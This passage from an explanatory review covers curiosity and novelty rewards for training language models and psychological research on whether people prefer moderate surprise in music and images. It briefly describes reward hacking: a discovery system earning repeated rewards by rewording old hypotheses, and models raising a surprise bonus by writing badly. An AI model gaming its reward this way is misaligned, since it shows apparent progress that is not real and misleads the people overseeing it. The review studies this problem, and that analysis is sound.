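| GRPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 45.2 | 62.5 |
| GRPO with AEnt | 46.8 | 64.4 |

The gains are small and do not seem to come from the thermostat. When Shen replaced it with a fixed weight and kept the clamp, the scores were similar. But with the fixed weight, entropy surged midway through training, and the answers grew longer as the model repeated reasoning patterns that did not improve its results. The thermostat prevented this, so its benefit was shorter answers at the same accuracy.

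### A curiosity bonus with a cap

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward individual answers that are surprising to the model. They first considered counting how often similar answers came up, as in the maze. To do this, they converted the model's internal representation of each answer into a short code and counted the codes. But most answers got the same code or neighbouring ones, so nearly every chain of reasoning looked familiar.

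They turned to the model's own probabilities. An answer's surprise here is the average over its tokens, in natural logarithms instead of bits, and is closely related to perplexity. Since a model can always raise this by writing badly, they capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward:

total reward = task reward + ω × min(|task reward| / κ, α × surprise)

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the sign of the task reward. In the experiments κ was 3 and α was 1, so the bonus could never be worth more than ω times a third of the task reward. The weight ω changes over the course of training. With ω at 1 and task rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the formula gives:

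| Answer | Typical token probability | Surprise | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and familiar | 95% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Right and unfamiliar | 60% | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| Right, with mostly improbable text | 5% | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and confident | 95% | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 60% | 0.51 | −0.67 |

The cap applies when the typical token probability is below about 72%. Below that, stranger text gets no additional reward, and no wrong answer can outscore a right one. The bonus also penalizes confident mistakes more than less confident ones. An entropy bonus can't do this, because it depends on the whole probability distribution and is the same whichever token the model picks.

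Dai and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base model for 300 steps. The capped bonus raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 48.2% with GRPO alone to 50.6%. It also kept the model's confidence informative. Right answers at first had lower surprise than wrong ones, and this difference disappeared during training with GRPO alone but remained with the bonus.

The cap was not enough without a schedule for reducing ω. When ω stayed constant, average accuracy was 48.2%, no better than without a bonus, and entropy kept fluctuating. Reducing ω steadily gave 48.7%, and reducing it along a curve gave 49.7%. Keeping the bonus strong early and then removing it abruptly gave the best result. The results table does not report the spread between repeated runs, so the ranking of the schedules is less certain than it appears.

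The formulas also suggest a weakness in the cap. GRPO divides each answer's lead over the group average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, seven of them confident and one hesitant. The seven score −0.95 and the one scores −0.67. After the division, the hesitant answer leads by 2.65, the same lead a single right answer among seven wrong ones would have without any bonus. Because the answers in this group differ only in surprise, GRPO scales that difference up to the same size however low the cap is. The model then learns to give unusual wrong answers more often. That might be useful exploration on a problem it cannot yet solve, but it might also explain part of the harm from a bonus that never fades. Dividing by a fixed number instead would preserve the cap's limit.

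Dai and colleagues tested a second bonus that comes closer to measuring ignorance. They trained several estimators of future reward on different samples of the same data and rewarded disagreement among them, with the same kind of cap. With PPO, another training algorithm, using sixteen estimators raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.6%, while using two made almost no difference. The disagreement shrank during training, as expected if the estimators were learning.

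### Novel phrases and good writing

Novelty is also used to score finished text. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and a phrase has high n-gram novelty if its n-grams are rare or absent in a large body of text. Computers can check this against trillions of words, so it is a tempting measure of creativity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it against the judgement of 26 professional writers.

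The writers read short passages of fiction, half by people and half by language models. The human passages came from *The New Yorker*, and most of the others came from OLMo and OLMo-2, two open models whose training data is public. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and was novel. Saakyan and colleagues counted an expression as creative only if it met all three conditions. They collected 8,618 annotations.

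An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. But even in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, writers judged expressions not creative about 91% of the time. Creative expressions are rare, and the writers marked only about 7% of all expressions as novel, so a high score raises the chances from a low base. The measure also missed some creative expressions. A quarter of them scored below average, including the line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words in an ordinary order.

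In text by the open models, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to fit their context. Each increase of one standard deviation lowered the odds of fitting by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, the newer and larger of the two. Human writing showed no such relation. People usually have a reason for choosing an unusual phrase, but these models seem to produce unusual phrases partly because they lose track of the passage. In a smaller test, GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which had very high n-gram novelty but didn't fit its context. Training a model to maximise n-gram novelty would reward such phrases.

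Saakyan and colleagues found that a language model's novelty ratings agreed with expert preferences on a separate set of texts better than an n-gram measure did. The models they tried were weakest at spotting expressions that don't fit their context, which is the fault a novelty reward is most likely to produce.

### More original, less useful

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) made models more original without training them on any reward. They gave a model pairs of instructions such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", found the weights that mattered most for the first kind but not for the second, and strengthened those weights. They did this with six open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and people rated the outputs without knowing which version of a model had produced them.

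In one test, the models had to suggest unusual uses for common objects. The altered models' ideas scored 0.36 standard deviations higher for originality and 0.43 higher for surprise, on average over the six models, but lower for usefulness. One altered model proposed hollowing out a book and fitting it with wooden strips to make a giant marimba. Raters found this more original and surprising, but less useful, than an unaltered model's suggestion to turn a book into a planter.

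Schapiro and colleagues consider the loss predictable because the unaltered models' ideas already showed the same trade-off. They also found evidence that the weights involved in divergent thinking can't be cleanly separated from those involved in factual reasoning. The trade-off is avoidable, since Li and colleagues improved variety and quality at the same time. But their reward included quality, whereas strengthening weights for "Surprise me" takes no account of whether an idea would work.

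### Surprise as a guide for automated science

All of these methods act on how varied or unusual a model's text is, which is weak evidence that the model has found anything out. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, published in November 2026, argues against mistaking random sampling for curiosity. Sampling more randomly makes improbable tokens more likely everywhere, including where the model has nothing to learn. A curious system would need a way to choose questions whose answers would change what it believes.

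Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *AutoDiscovery*, which looks for findings in a set of data without a research question from a person. It works in a loop:

1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the data.
2. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, and uses the answers to estimate its initial belief.
3. The model writes and runs code to test the hypothesis.
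4. The system shows the model the results and asks again.
5. The size of the change in belief becomes the reward, and the search spends more of its effort on lines of enquiry that have earned a lot.

The reward is a form of information gain. In the simplest version, a model that moves from 20% to 90% confidence in a hypothesis gains about 1.65 bits, while one that had already predicted the result gains almost nothing.

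On 21 real datasets, from fields such as biology and economics, the system found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the language model than competing search methods did. People with expertise in the subject were also surprised by about two thirds of its discoveries, but not by the rest. A model can be surprised because it lacks knowledge that specialists take for granted. Mistakes in its own code can also surprise it, because wrong results are often unexpected.

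The guarantees for information gain assume that the agent updates its beliefs exactly and keeps them. A language model with fixed weights doesn't do this unless the system feeds earlier findings back to it. A June 2026 follow-up to *AutoDiscovery* found that the search had been collecting spurious rewards because beliefs were never updated. Suppose the system discovers, against the model's expectation, that older customers return fewer purchases. If it later tests whether younger customers return more, and the model starts from its original belief, the same fact earns a second reward. The system can keep earning rewards by rewording old hypotheses, which is much easier than finding new ones.

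## Do people like a middling amount of surprise best?

Most of the rewards in the preceding sections keep growing with novelty or surprise until a designer caps them. Human enjoyment may have a natural limit. Many psychologists believe that people enjoy a tune or a picture more as it becomes less predictable, up to a point, and then less, so that a graph of enjoyment against unpredictability forms an inverted U. Researchers have tested this idea for over a century and still disagree about the results.

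### Wundt's curve and Berlyne's two responses

According to *Less is more* (Tang, Cunningham and Walther, 2025), the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed the curve in the nineteenth century to describe the intensity of simple sensations such as light, rather than art. A faint light leaves people indifferent, a stronger one pleases them and a glaring one hurts.

Daniel Berlyne, the psychologist who distinguished novelty from surprise, extended the curve to art and curiosity in the 1960s and 1970s. He replaced intensity with arousal potential, a stimulus's power to excite people. Marin, Lampatz and colleagues (2016), in *Berlyne Revisited*, describe the features that contribute to it. Some are physical, such as brightness, and some are ecological, such as a link with food or danger. Others, such as novelty, complexity, surprise and uncertainty, are "collative", meaning that the observer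 notices them only by comparing the stimulus with other things or with expectations. Berlyne thought that collative features excite people most.

To explain why liking eventually falls, Berlyne proposed that two systems in the brain respond to arousal in opposite ways. The reward system starts to respond at a low level and soon reaches its maximum. The aversion system starts later but can grow stronger. Liking is the difference between them:

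liking = reward response − aversion response

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward response starts at level 1 and gains 2 points per level, up to a maximum of 8 points. The aversion response starts at level 5 and gains 3 points per level, up to a maximum of 12 points.

| Arousal potential | Reward response | Aversion response | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
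| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| 15 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

Neither response has a peak in the middle. The inverted U appears only because one starts before the other.

A stimulus becomes less novel each time a person encounters it, so its level falls. *Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music* quotes Berlyne's prediction that people will find a strange and complex stimulus unpleasant at first, less so with each repetition, then pleasant, and finally neither. In the example, a piece of music that starts at level 9 would move up the table, rising from −4 to a peak of 8 and then falling to 0.

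The theory's claim that complexity raises arousal has held up better than its claim that liking depends on arousal. Marin and colleagues note that even studies that found no inverted U have reported that people feel more aroused by more complex or novel stimuli. In their own experiment with music, ratings of complexity and arousal correlated above 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. But they acknowledge that brain research has not supported arousal as Berlyne conceived it, and that critics have faulted him for neglecting understanding, emotion and the setting in which people encounter art.

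### Liking what is easy to take in

Rolf Reber and colleagues proposed a rival view in 2004, the processing-fluency theory, which holds that people like what they can take in easily. In their theory, ease feels good in itself, and people attribute the good feeling to whatever they are looking at or listening to. Symmetry, strong contrast and having seen a picture before all make it easier to process. The theory can therefore explain the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something simply by encountering it repeatedly. It also fits a preference for typical examples. Tang and colleagues cite studies in which people found faces more attractive the closer they were to the average face, with similar results for colours, animals and cars.

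In its simplest form, this theory predicts that liking falls steadily as complexity grows and rises steadily with repetition. But few people enjoy looking at a blank wall, even though it is very easy to take in. Supporters of the theory answer that people discount the feeling of ease when its source is obvious. Someone looking at a very simple pattern can tell why it is easy to process and doesn't mistake the ease for beauty. Liking would then be low for very simple patterns as well as very complex ones, which produces an inverted U without any aversion system. Berlyne also had a second model, in which repetition makes a stimulus easier to process but also more tedious, and the tedium outweighs the ease when the stimulus is simple.

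Madison and Schiölde (2017) reasoned in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* that, if Berlyne was right, repeated listening should make simple music less enjoyable and complex music more enjoyable. They chose 40 instrumental excerpts at four levels of complexity from 80 that eight musicians had rated. The listeners did not know the pieces but were familiar with the general style, which was close to pop and rock. They heard each excerpt 28 times over about four weeks. Liking rose at all four levels, with no sign of decline even for the simplest pieces. The best predictor of liking was whether a person had listened to similar music before.

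Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, found the opposite when they played the same twelve melodies seven times in one sitting. Liking fell from the first round to the last, which they attribute to boredom. Madison and Schiölde had already noted that earlier experiments with falling ratings mostly used single melody lines, synthetic sound or repetition within one session, and Gold and colleagues' experiment had all three. Everyday listening is closer to one hearing a day, so the rising ratings are probably a better guide to it. But they don't refute Berlyne, because 28 hearings may be too few for anyone to tire of a tune.

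### Fifty studies or fifteen

The theory can be defended in that way in many experiments, which is why researchers disagree about how much evidence there is for it. *Back to the inverted-U for music preference* (Chmiel and Schubert, 2017) reviewed 57 studies of musical taste from the previous 115 years. It classed 50 as compatible with the inverted U, five as mixed and two as incompatible, and warned against dismissing the model. Gold and colleagues cite the same review to show that the evidence is mixed, because only 15 of the 57 studies found an inverted U.

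The counts differ because they measure different things. Chmiel and Schubert counted every study compatible with a "segmented" inverted U, including studies that show only part of the curve. In the invented example, a researcher whose pieces all lie between levels 1 and 5 will find that liking rises with complexity, and one whose pieces lie between 5 and 9 will find that it falls. Both results fit part of the curve. Gold and colleagues appear to count only studies in which liking both rose and fell. If their 15 studies are all among the 50, the other 35 fit the curve without showing all of it.

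In *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference* (2019), Chmiel and Schubert had 94 people listen to five pieces ten times each over three weeks. Liking formed an inverted U when plotted against how complex or how unusual people found the music, but rose throughout when plotted against familiarity. Chmiel and Schubert describe the rising line as consistent with a segment of the inverted U.

It is reasonable to count segments, since a study with a narrow range of music could never have shown the whole curve. But it also means that very few results can count against the theory, as a comparison with the simplest form of processing fluency shows:

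| As complexity grows, liking … | Inverted U | Simple processing fluency |
|---|---|---|
| rises | Compatible, if all the stimuli are fairly simple | Incompatible |
| falls | Compatible, if all the stimuli are fairly complex | Compatible |
| rises, then falls | Compatible | Incompatible |
| falls, then rises | Incompatible | Incompatible |

A study in which liking falls with complexity fits both theories and so favors neither. According to Gold and colleagues, many of the studies outside the fifteen found that people prefer typical or familiar music, which they experience as simpler. Processing fluency predicts this preference, so 50 out of 57 overstates the support for Berlyne against his rivals. Fifteen out of 57 is too low, because it counts studies that could not have found the full curve as failures to find it.

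To test this fairly, researchers would have to measure complexity separately from liking, cover a wide range of complexity, and ideally say beforehand where liking should peak. Gold and colleagues complain that even the fifteen successful studies used different and arbitrary measures of complexity, which makes their results hard to combine.

The theory is easier to test at the extremes, where it predicts that repetition will eventually make a forbidding piece enjoyable. In *Emptying rooms* (2018), Chmiel and Schubert played people one extreme piece and one moderately unusual piece once a week for three weeks. Only the ratings of the moderately unusual piece were compatible with the curve. For 32% of listeners, liking of the extreme piece stayed at or near the bottom of the scale. In the experiment with five pieces, the two most unusual ones also remained unpopular however often people heard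 them. Chmiel and Schubert, who had defended the model a year earlier, concluded that it might not hold for extreme music.

A defender of Berlyne could reply that the aversion response has a maximum. In the invented example, a piece at level 15 would have to drop six levels before anyone liked it more, and three or even ten hearings might not be enough. But nobody knows what level a real piece of music starts at, so defenders can keep the theory this way without adding a testable prediction.

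### Measuring the surprise in a melody

Gold and colleagues tried to meet the stricter standard by measuring complexity with a computer model. The model learned from 903 folk songs and chorale melodies, then predicted each note of a new melody from the notes before it. They calculated each note's surprise with the same formula used for curious agents, and took the entropy of the model's forecast as the listener's uncertainty. They averaged both quantities over each melody, giving longer notes more weight.

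The first of their two experiments used 55 half-minute excerpts of real music from many styles and periods, each reduced to a single melody and played on a synthetic flute. Forty-three people rated how much they liked each one from 1 to 7, and the researchers left out any melody that a listener recognised. Liking fell along a curve as surprise increased. The curve is unlikely to be due to chance, but it improved the predictions only slightly. A statistical model with the curve explained 26.3% of the differences between ratings, compared with 25.3% for a straight line.

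From the published coefficients, liking was highest for melodies about 1.2 standard deviations less surprising than average, so the peak was toward the predictable end of the set rather than in the middle. Few melodies were simpler than that, because Gold and colleagues used real music and left out scales and repeated single notes. The evidence that liking drops for very simple melodies therefore comes from a few excerpts.

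In the second experiment, 27 other people heard twelve of the melodies, chosen to cover the full range of surprise. This time people liked the middle of the range best, and the best-fitting curve rose and fell evenly around the average. But the researchers had changed the selection of music, the listeners and the rating method, so it is hard to say why the peak moved.

The model's measure of surprise corresponds only loosely to the surprise people feel. Gold and colleagues chose among versions of the model by comparing them with the ratings of 24 other listeners, who judged how unexpected the music was as it played. The best-fitting version explained 13% of the variation in those ratings.

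Other studies of melodies also found a curve. In *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning*, people without musical training liked moderately predictable melodies more than highly predictable or unpredictable ones. *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* reports that the surrounding melodies shifted people's ratings of liking and predictability but hardly changed the relation between the two. These results make an inverted U for short melodies fairly credible, at least among listeners used to Western music.

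### The best surprises come when the listener feels sure

A curve for surprise alone ignores how certain the listener was about what would come next. In *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*, Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019) used a computer model to calculate the surprise and uncertainty of 80,000 chords from US Billboard hits. Listeners' pleasure ratings were highest for very surprising chords at points where the listener could be fairly sure what would follow, and for expected chords at points where many continuations were possible.

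Neither kind has moderate surprise, so a simple inverted U would not account for either. It would give equally startling chords the same score whether the song was predictable or chaotic, although listeners react differently in the two cases.

Gold and colleagues' first experiment fits only half of this pattern. They sorted melodies into six groups, by low, medium or high surprise and by low or high uncertainty. People liked high surprise least at both levels of uncertainty. However, they preferred low surprise to medium among melodies that were hard to predict, and liked the two about equally among the more predictable ones. The evidence that uncertainty changes the effect of surprise was also borderline, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance 6% of the time if uncertainty had no such influence.

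The conflict over high surprise may come from averaging. If nineteen chords in a song carry 1 bit of surprise each and one carries 9 bits, the average is only 1.4 bits, so a song with a single thrilling chord can still have a low average. A whole melody has a high average only if surprises come often, and then the listener soon stops feeling sure of anything. Also, even the oddest chord in a hit song is one that a large audience has accepted, so Cheung and colleagues' range of surprise may end before the point where listeners start to dislike it.

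But averaging cannot explain everything. In *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023) played 50 of the earlier melodies to 24 people in a brain scanner, who rated their liking continuously with a joystick. They again averaged surprise over whole melodies, but reported the strongest liking for the same two combinations as Cheung and colleagues. In all three studies, people liked predictable music more when they were unsure what would come next, but the results differ for strong surprises in a predictable setting.

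The brain scans don't settle the question either. Cheung and colleagues found that activity in the amygdala, the hippocampus and the auditory cortex reflected the combination of surprise and uncertainty, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system, reflected only uncertainty. In the 2023 study, Gold and colleagues found that the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, did respond to the combination. They take this as support for their view that the pleasure comes from learning how the music works.

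### An average curve can hide opposite tastes

Average ratings can form an inverted U even if the typical person doesn't prefer the middle. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) showed 30 people 144 grey images, each filled with circles, squares, triangles or hexagons of various sizes. Each image appeared for one second, and participants rated how much they liked it from 1 to 9. In a second round, they rated its complexity. The researchers also measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file, since more detailed images are harder to compress. The two complexity measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95.

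The average ratings formed the familiar inverted U. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar patterns of liking, and it worked best with two groups. Twenty people liked the images less as they became more complex and the other ten liked them more, so neither group as a whole preferred the middle.

Invented ratings show how this can happen:

| Image | Average of the 20 who prefer simple images | Average of the 10 who prefer complex images | Average of all 30 |
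|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Complex | 3 | 7 | 4.3 |

The medium image has the highest average liking because both groups find it acceptable, although it is nobody's favourite. This effect depends on how steeply each group's liking changes. If both groups' liking followed a straight line, the average would too, with no peak in the middle.

We can't conclude that the curve is always an illusion created by averaging. *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* describes a later experiment by Branka Spehar and colleagues that found four groups of people using fractal-like images. As before, one group preferred simple images and another complex ones, but a third preferred images of medium complexity and a fourth had no clear preference. In Gold and colleagues' first two experiments, the individual curve bent downwards for 31 of 43 listeners and for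 23 of 27, compared with about half expected by chance. At most this many listeners liked medium surprise best, because a curve can also bend downwards while falling all the way.

In the first experiment, listeners who scored higher on a questionnaire about musical skills and experience had sharper preferences and leaned towards less surprising melodies. Gold and colleagues suggest that skilled listeners may make more confident predictions and so notice more when those predictions are wrong. But on average, the listeners in the experiment scored well below the norm for musical sophistication, so the finding is weak evidence about experts.

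### Beautiful, pleasant or liked

The shape of the curve also depends on the question. Marin and colleagues divided 206 women into groups and showed them 96 photographs of scenes, the same photographs turned into cartoons, or 96 paintings. Everyone rated how complex, arousing and familiar the pictures were. In addition, each person rated only one of three things: how beautiful they were, how pleasant, or how much she liked them. In a second experiment, 77 women without musical training did the same for 92 excerpts of music, each 15 seconds long. The results for paintings and music, after the researchers had allowed for familiarity, were:

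| Stimuli | Beauty | Pleasantness | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and cartoons | No clear relation to complexity | No clear relation | No clear relation |
| Paintings | Rises with complexity (0.26) | Falls slightly (−0.16) | No clear relation |
| Music | Inverted U | Falls (−0.26) | Rises (0.29) |

The numbers are all fairly weak correlations. Four sets of stimuli and three questions gave twelve chances to find an inverted U, and it appeared once. For the same pieces of music, a researcher would conclude that people prefer simplicity if they asked only about pleasantness, but complexity if they asked only about liking. Berlyne partly allowed for this when he wrote that different measures of enjoyment might not share one basis in the body. But most later researchers have picked one measure without explaining why, which makes their results hard to compare.

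Complexity, like enjoyment, comes in different kinds. Marin and colleagues describe earlier research in which the beauty of pictures rose steadily with the number and variety of their elements. As pictures became more disorganised, their beauty first fell and then rose, which is the only pattern in the earlier comparison that fits neither theory. Only variation in symmetry showed some sign of an inverted U.

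Interest need not peak at the same level of complexity as liking. Tang and colleagues note that ratings of interest and pleasure usually go together for pictures, but a horror film can hold someone's attention to the end without being pleasant. If interest keeps rising after liking has started to fall, measuring how long people look or listen will put the peak at a higher level of complexity than asking them what they enjoy.

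### People, parrots and three kinds of sound

In October 2026, Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues published *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, which reports an experiment that measured listening time, interest and liking together. To find out whether the inverted U is unique to people, they tested 32 humans and 12 budgerigars, small parrots that learn their calls from one another.

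Both species heard rapid sequences made from the same ten tones. In the simplest kind, one pattern of ten tones repeated for 20 seconds. In the medium kind, each pattern played four times before a new one replaced it. In the most complex kind, the order was random. The birds could choose among three perches in an aviary, and the people among three mats on the floor. Two of the three places each played a different kind of sequence while the listener stayed there, and the third was silent. The researchers told the people only to explore the area.

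| Sound | Average surprise per tone (bits) | Birds, seconds per visit | People, seconds per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeating pattern | 0.35 | 93.7 | 5.50 |
| Changing patterns | 1.87 | 109.5 | 6.28 |
| Random order | 3.50 | 78.9 | 6.12 |
| Silence | – | 129.2 | 5.86 |

Both species stayed longer with the changing patterns than with either of the other two sounds. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals and sessions, although the adjustment reversed the order of the other two sounds for the birds. Bellmann and colleagues describe the result as consistent with an inverted U, but add that three levels of complexity are too few to establish the exact shape.

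The evidence that people found random sequences less attractive than changing ones is weak. The raw averages differ by 0.16 seconds, or less than 3%, and there was no difference among the men. The budgerigars stayed longest in silence. If silence counts as the simplest stimulus, their behaviour doesn't follow an inverted U. Bellmann and colleagues suggest that budgerigars are wary of anything unfamiliar. That would explain why they avoided the sounds, but it leaves only the comparison among sounds as support for the curve.

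The human participants also rated the sequences from 1 to 7. They found the changing and random sequences more interesting than the repeating one, with no clear difference between the two, so interest did not reliably drop at the highest complexity. They liked all three about equally. Bellmann and colleagues compare this with the distinction between wanting and liking in addiction research. Their result is evidence about where people choose to spend time, which is closer to interest than to enjoyment.

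The participants rated the random sequences about as predictable as the changing ones, even though the random ones were almost twice as surprising by the computer model's measure. Bellmann and colleagues suggest a comparison with rain. Nobody can predict when the next drop will fall, but the overall sound stays the same. Participants may likewise have heard the random tones as a steady texture. If so, the "most complex" sound was not the most complex to its listeners, and calculating surprise tone by tone can put a stimulus in the wrong place on the curve.

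### The energy cost of looking

In December 2025, Tang and colleagues published evidence for a physical version of processing fluency. They proposed that people enjoy an image more when their visual system spends less energy on it. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and vision accounts for a large part of that.

The researchers used ratings from 1,118 people of how much they enjoyed looking at 4,914 photographs. To make a first estimate of energy, they ran the photographs through an artificial neural network trained to recognise objects and scenes, and counted how many of its units became active. Images that activated more units tended to have lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.16. Only 18 of 1,000 untrained networks with the same design showed a stronger negative relation, so the result seems to depend on having learned to recognise things. When they gave each layer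 of the trained network its own weight, activity predicted about 13% of the differences in enjoyment.

The second estimate came from brain scans of four people who viewed the same photographs. The scans measured changes in blood oxygen, which reflect how much energy each region is using. In most of the visual regions examined, activity was higher for images that the raters had enjoyed less. The correlations were small. The strongest was −0.10, in a region that responds to scenes, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in enjoyment. With only four people scanned, the data are weak evidence of how much this varies from person to person.

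Taken alone, the finding would make the blank wall the most enjoyable sight of all. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest that enjoyment depends on a balance:

liking = benefit of stimulation − energy cost

The benefit might be information or a direct effect on dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. Liking, which is the benefit minus the energy used to see the image, forms an inverted U if the benefit levels off while the energy used keeps growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image that takes c units of energy to see brings a benefit of 6√c. Liking would then be 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 for images that take 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 units. As in Berlyne's theory, two simple responses combine into a curve, but here the energy used in seeing takes the place of the aversion system.

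The experiment measured the effort of viewing images but not the benefit. However, Tang and colleagues found regions outside the visual system where activity rose with enjoyment, including parts of a network that is active when people think about themselves. They speculate that more complex images may seem more personally relevant, which could explain the rising side of the curve. Participants saw familiar kinds of scenes only briefly and weren't asked to think about them, so people who study a difficult painting may weigh the effort differently.

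The researchers also do not yet know whether energy use affects enjoyment or only accompanies something else that does, such as the complexity of the image. They write that experimenters would need to vary the two independently to find out.

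## Why would a learner prefer the middle, and do people chase noise too?

Berlyne explained the inverted U by two opposing responses to arousal. It could also come from a desire to learn. People learn nothing from a lesson they have already mastered and little from one far beyond them, so someone who only wanted to learn as much as possible would spend most of their time on lessons in between, and would seem to prefer moderate difficulty.

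*The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares seven psychological theories of how curiosity depends on knowledge, and concludes that the inverted-U curve is a side effect of trying to maximise knowledge. The paper is about what people want to find out about, which is closer to interest than to liking.

### Where one more lesson teaches most

Three of the seven theories imagine a learner with many tasks and too little time for all of them. Ten and colleagues show that these theories set the learner nearly the same goal:

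total knowledge = Σ importance × competence

The sum runs over all tasks, and competence is a number from 0 to 1, such as the chance of answering correctly. The next lesson is best spent on the task with the highest

value of a lesson = importance × gain in competence

The gain depends on the learning curve, the graph of competence against lessons taken. Some skills have an S-shaped curve, where progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Others show diminishing returns from the start. The table compares gains, in percentage points, for two invented tasks. In the S-shaped one, competence after n lessons is 1/(1 + e^(4.5 − n)). In the other, each lesson removes 30% of the remaining ignorance.

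| Lessons so far | S-shaped: competence | S-shaped: gain from next lesson | Diminishing returns: competence | Diminishing returns: gain from next lesson | Same gain × lessons so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.8 | 0% | 30.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | 10.7 | 51% | 14.7 | 29.4 |
| 4 | 38% | 24.5 | 76% | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| 6 | 82% | 10.7 | 88% | 3.5 | 21.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 1.8 | 94% | 1.7 | 13.8 |

On the S-shaped curve, a lesson is worth most in the middle. If lessons are very short, the gain from each is proportional to b × (1 − b), where b is competence, and this is highest at b = 0.5. On the diminishing-returns curve, the first lesson is worth most. If all of a learner's tasks have this curve and are equally important, the learner should always pick the newest one, so no inverted U appears.

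An inverted U can also arise without an S-shaped curve. Dubey and Griffiths, whose theory is one of the seven, assume that things a person has met often are more likely to come up again, so their importance grows with exposure. To represent this, the last column of the table multiplies each gain by the number of earlier lessons. The result is again an inverted U, which peaks at a competence of about 63%.

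Even with S-shaped learning curves, the half-mastered task is not always the best choice. Suppose a learner is at 50% on a task with a slow curve and at 10% on a task with a fast curve. If a lesson adds 5 points on the first task and 9 on the second, the learner should choose the second, even though they are worse at it. Ten and colleagues stress that none of these theories makes the middle best in general, so researchers shouldn't expect to find a preference for the middle everywhere.

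Always choosing the largest immediate gain has a drawback too. The first lesson on the S-shaped curve adds only 1.8 points, so a learner who could gain 2 points elsewhere would not start that task. Lopes and Oudeyer argued that this strategy is close to optimal if returns diminish. But under that condition, the inverted U disappears when all tasks are equally important. The argument for chasing progress and the simplest derivation of the inverted U therefore rest on opposite assumptions.

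### Why a preference for the middle leads back to noise

A learner rarely knows the shape of a learning curve in advance. Other theories in the review describe simpler cues that people might use. In Berlyne's theory of conflict, curiosity depends on how strongly a question brings answers to mind and how evenly they compete:

curiosity = average strength of the answers × their entropy

Someone who has no idea which planet is hottest might weakly consider all eight. With an invented strength of 0.1 and an entropy of 3 bits, their curiosity is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Someone torn between Venus and Mercury might have a strength of 0.8 and an entropy of 1 bit, which gives 0.8. Someone who is sure of the answer has zero entropy and no curiosity. In John Atkinson's theory of achievement motivation, motivation is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This is the same formula as for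 the S-shaped curve, although Atkinson arrived at it from how people choose goals.

These cues work only if middling knowledge is a sign that more can be learned. Ten and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a randomly switching screen will turn black or white. A person will be right half the time however long they practise, so P × (1 − P) stays at 0.25, its highest possible value. A learner who sought middling competence would be drawn to a noisy television more than to anything else. Tracking changes in competence avoids this problem for people as it does for machines. But people's performance varies from one attempt to the next, so comparing a few recent attempts gives an unreliable estimate of progress, and gathering more attempts takes time.

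### Do people follow their own progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people play four online guessing games. Each game had its own family of cartoon monsters, and players guessed which of two foods a monster liked. In three games, the monster's appearance determined its preference, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the preference was random. After 15 compulsory rounds of each game, players had 250 rounds to divide as they wished. The researchers asked about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them there would be a test. The others were free to play whatever they liked.

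| Game | Share of rounds, test group | Share of rounds, free group |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Medium rule | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest rule | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who were trying to learn spent the most time on the random game, where there was nothing to learn. This may have been reasonable, since they expected questions about all four families, nobody had told them that one was random, and they were doing worst at that game. They also finished with slightly better scores than the free group, at 78.7% correct against 75.6%.

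Hou and colleagues cite this experiment as the inspiration for Learning Progress Monitoring, and write that people's strategy is naturally robust to noisy televisions. The table does not support that description. The evidence for progress comes from a model of each person's choices:

appeal of a game = w₁ × recent success rate + w₂ × recent progress

The success rate covers the last 15 rounds of that game, and progress is the change between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. This model fitted over 70% of people in each group better than a model with only success or only progress. Among people guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by a preference for games they often got wrong. The progress-guided players also spent less time on the random game.

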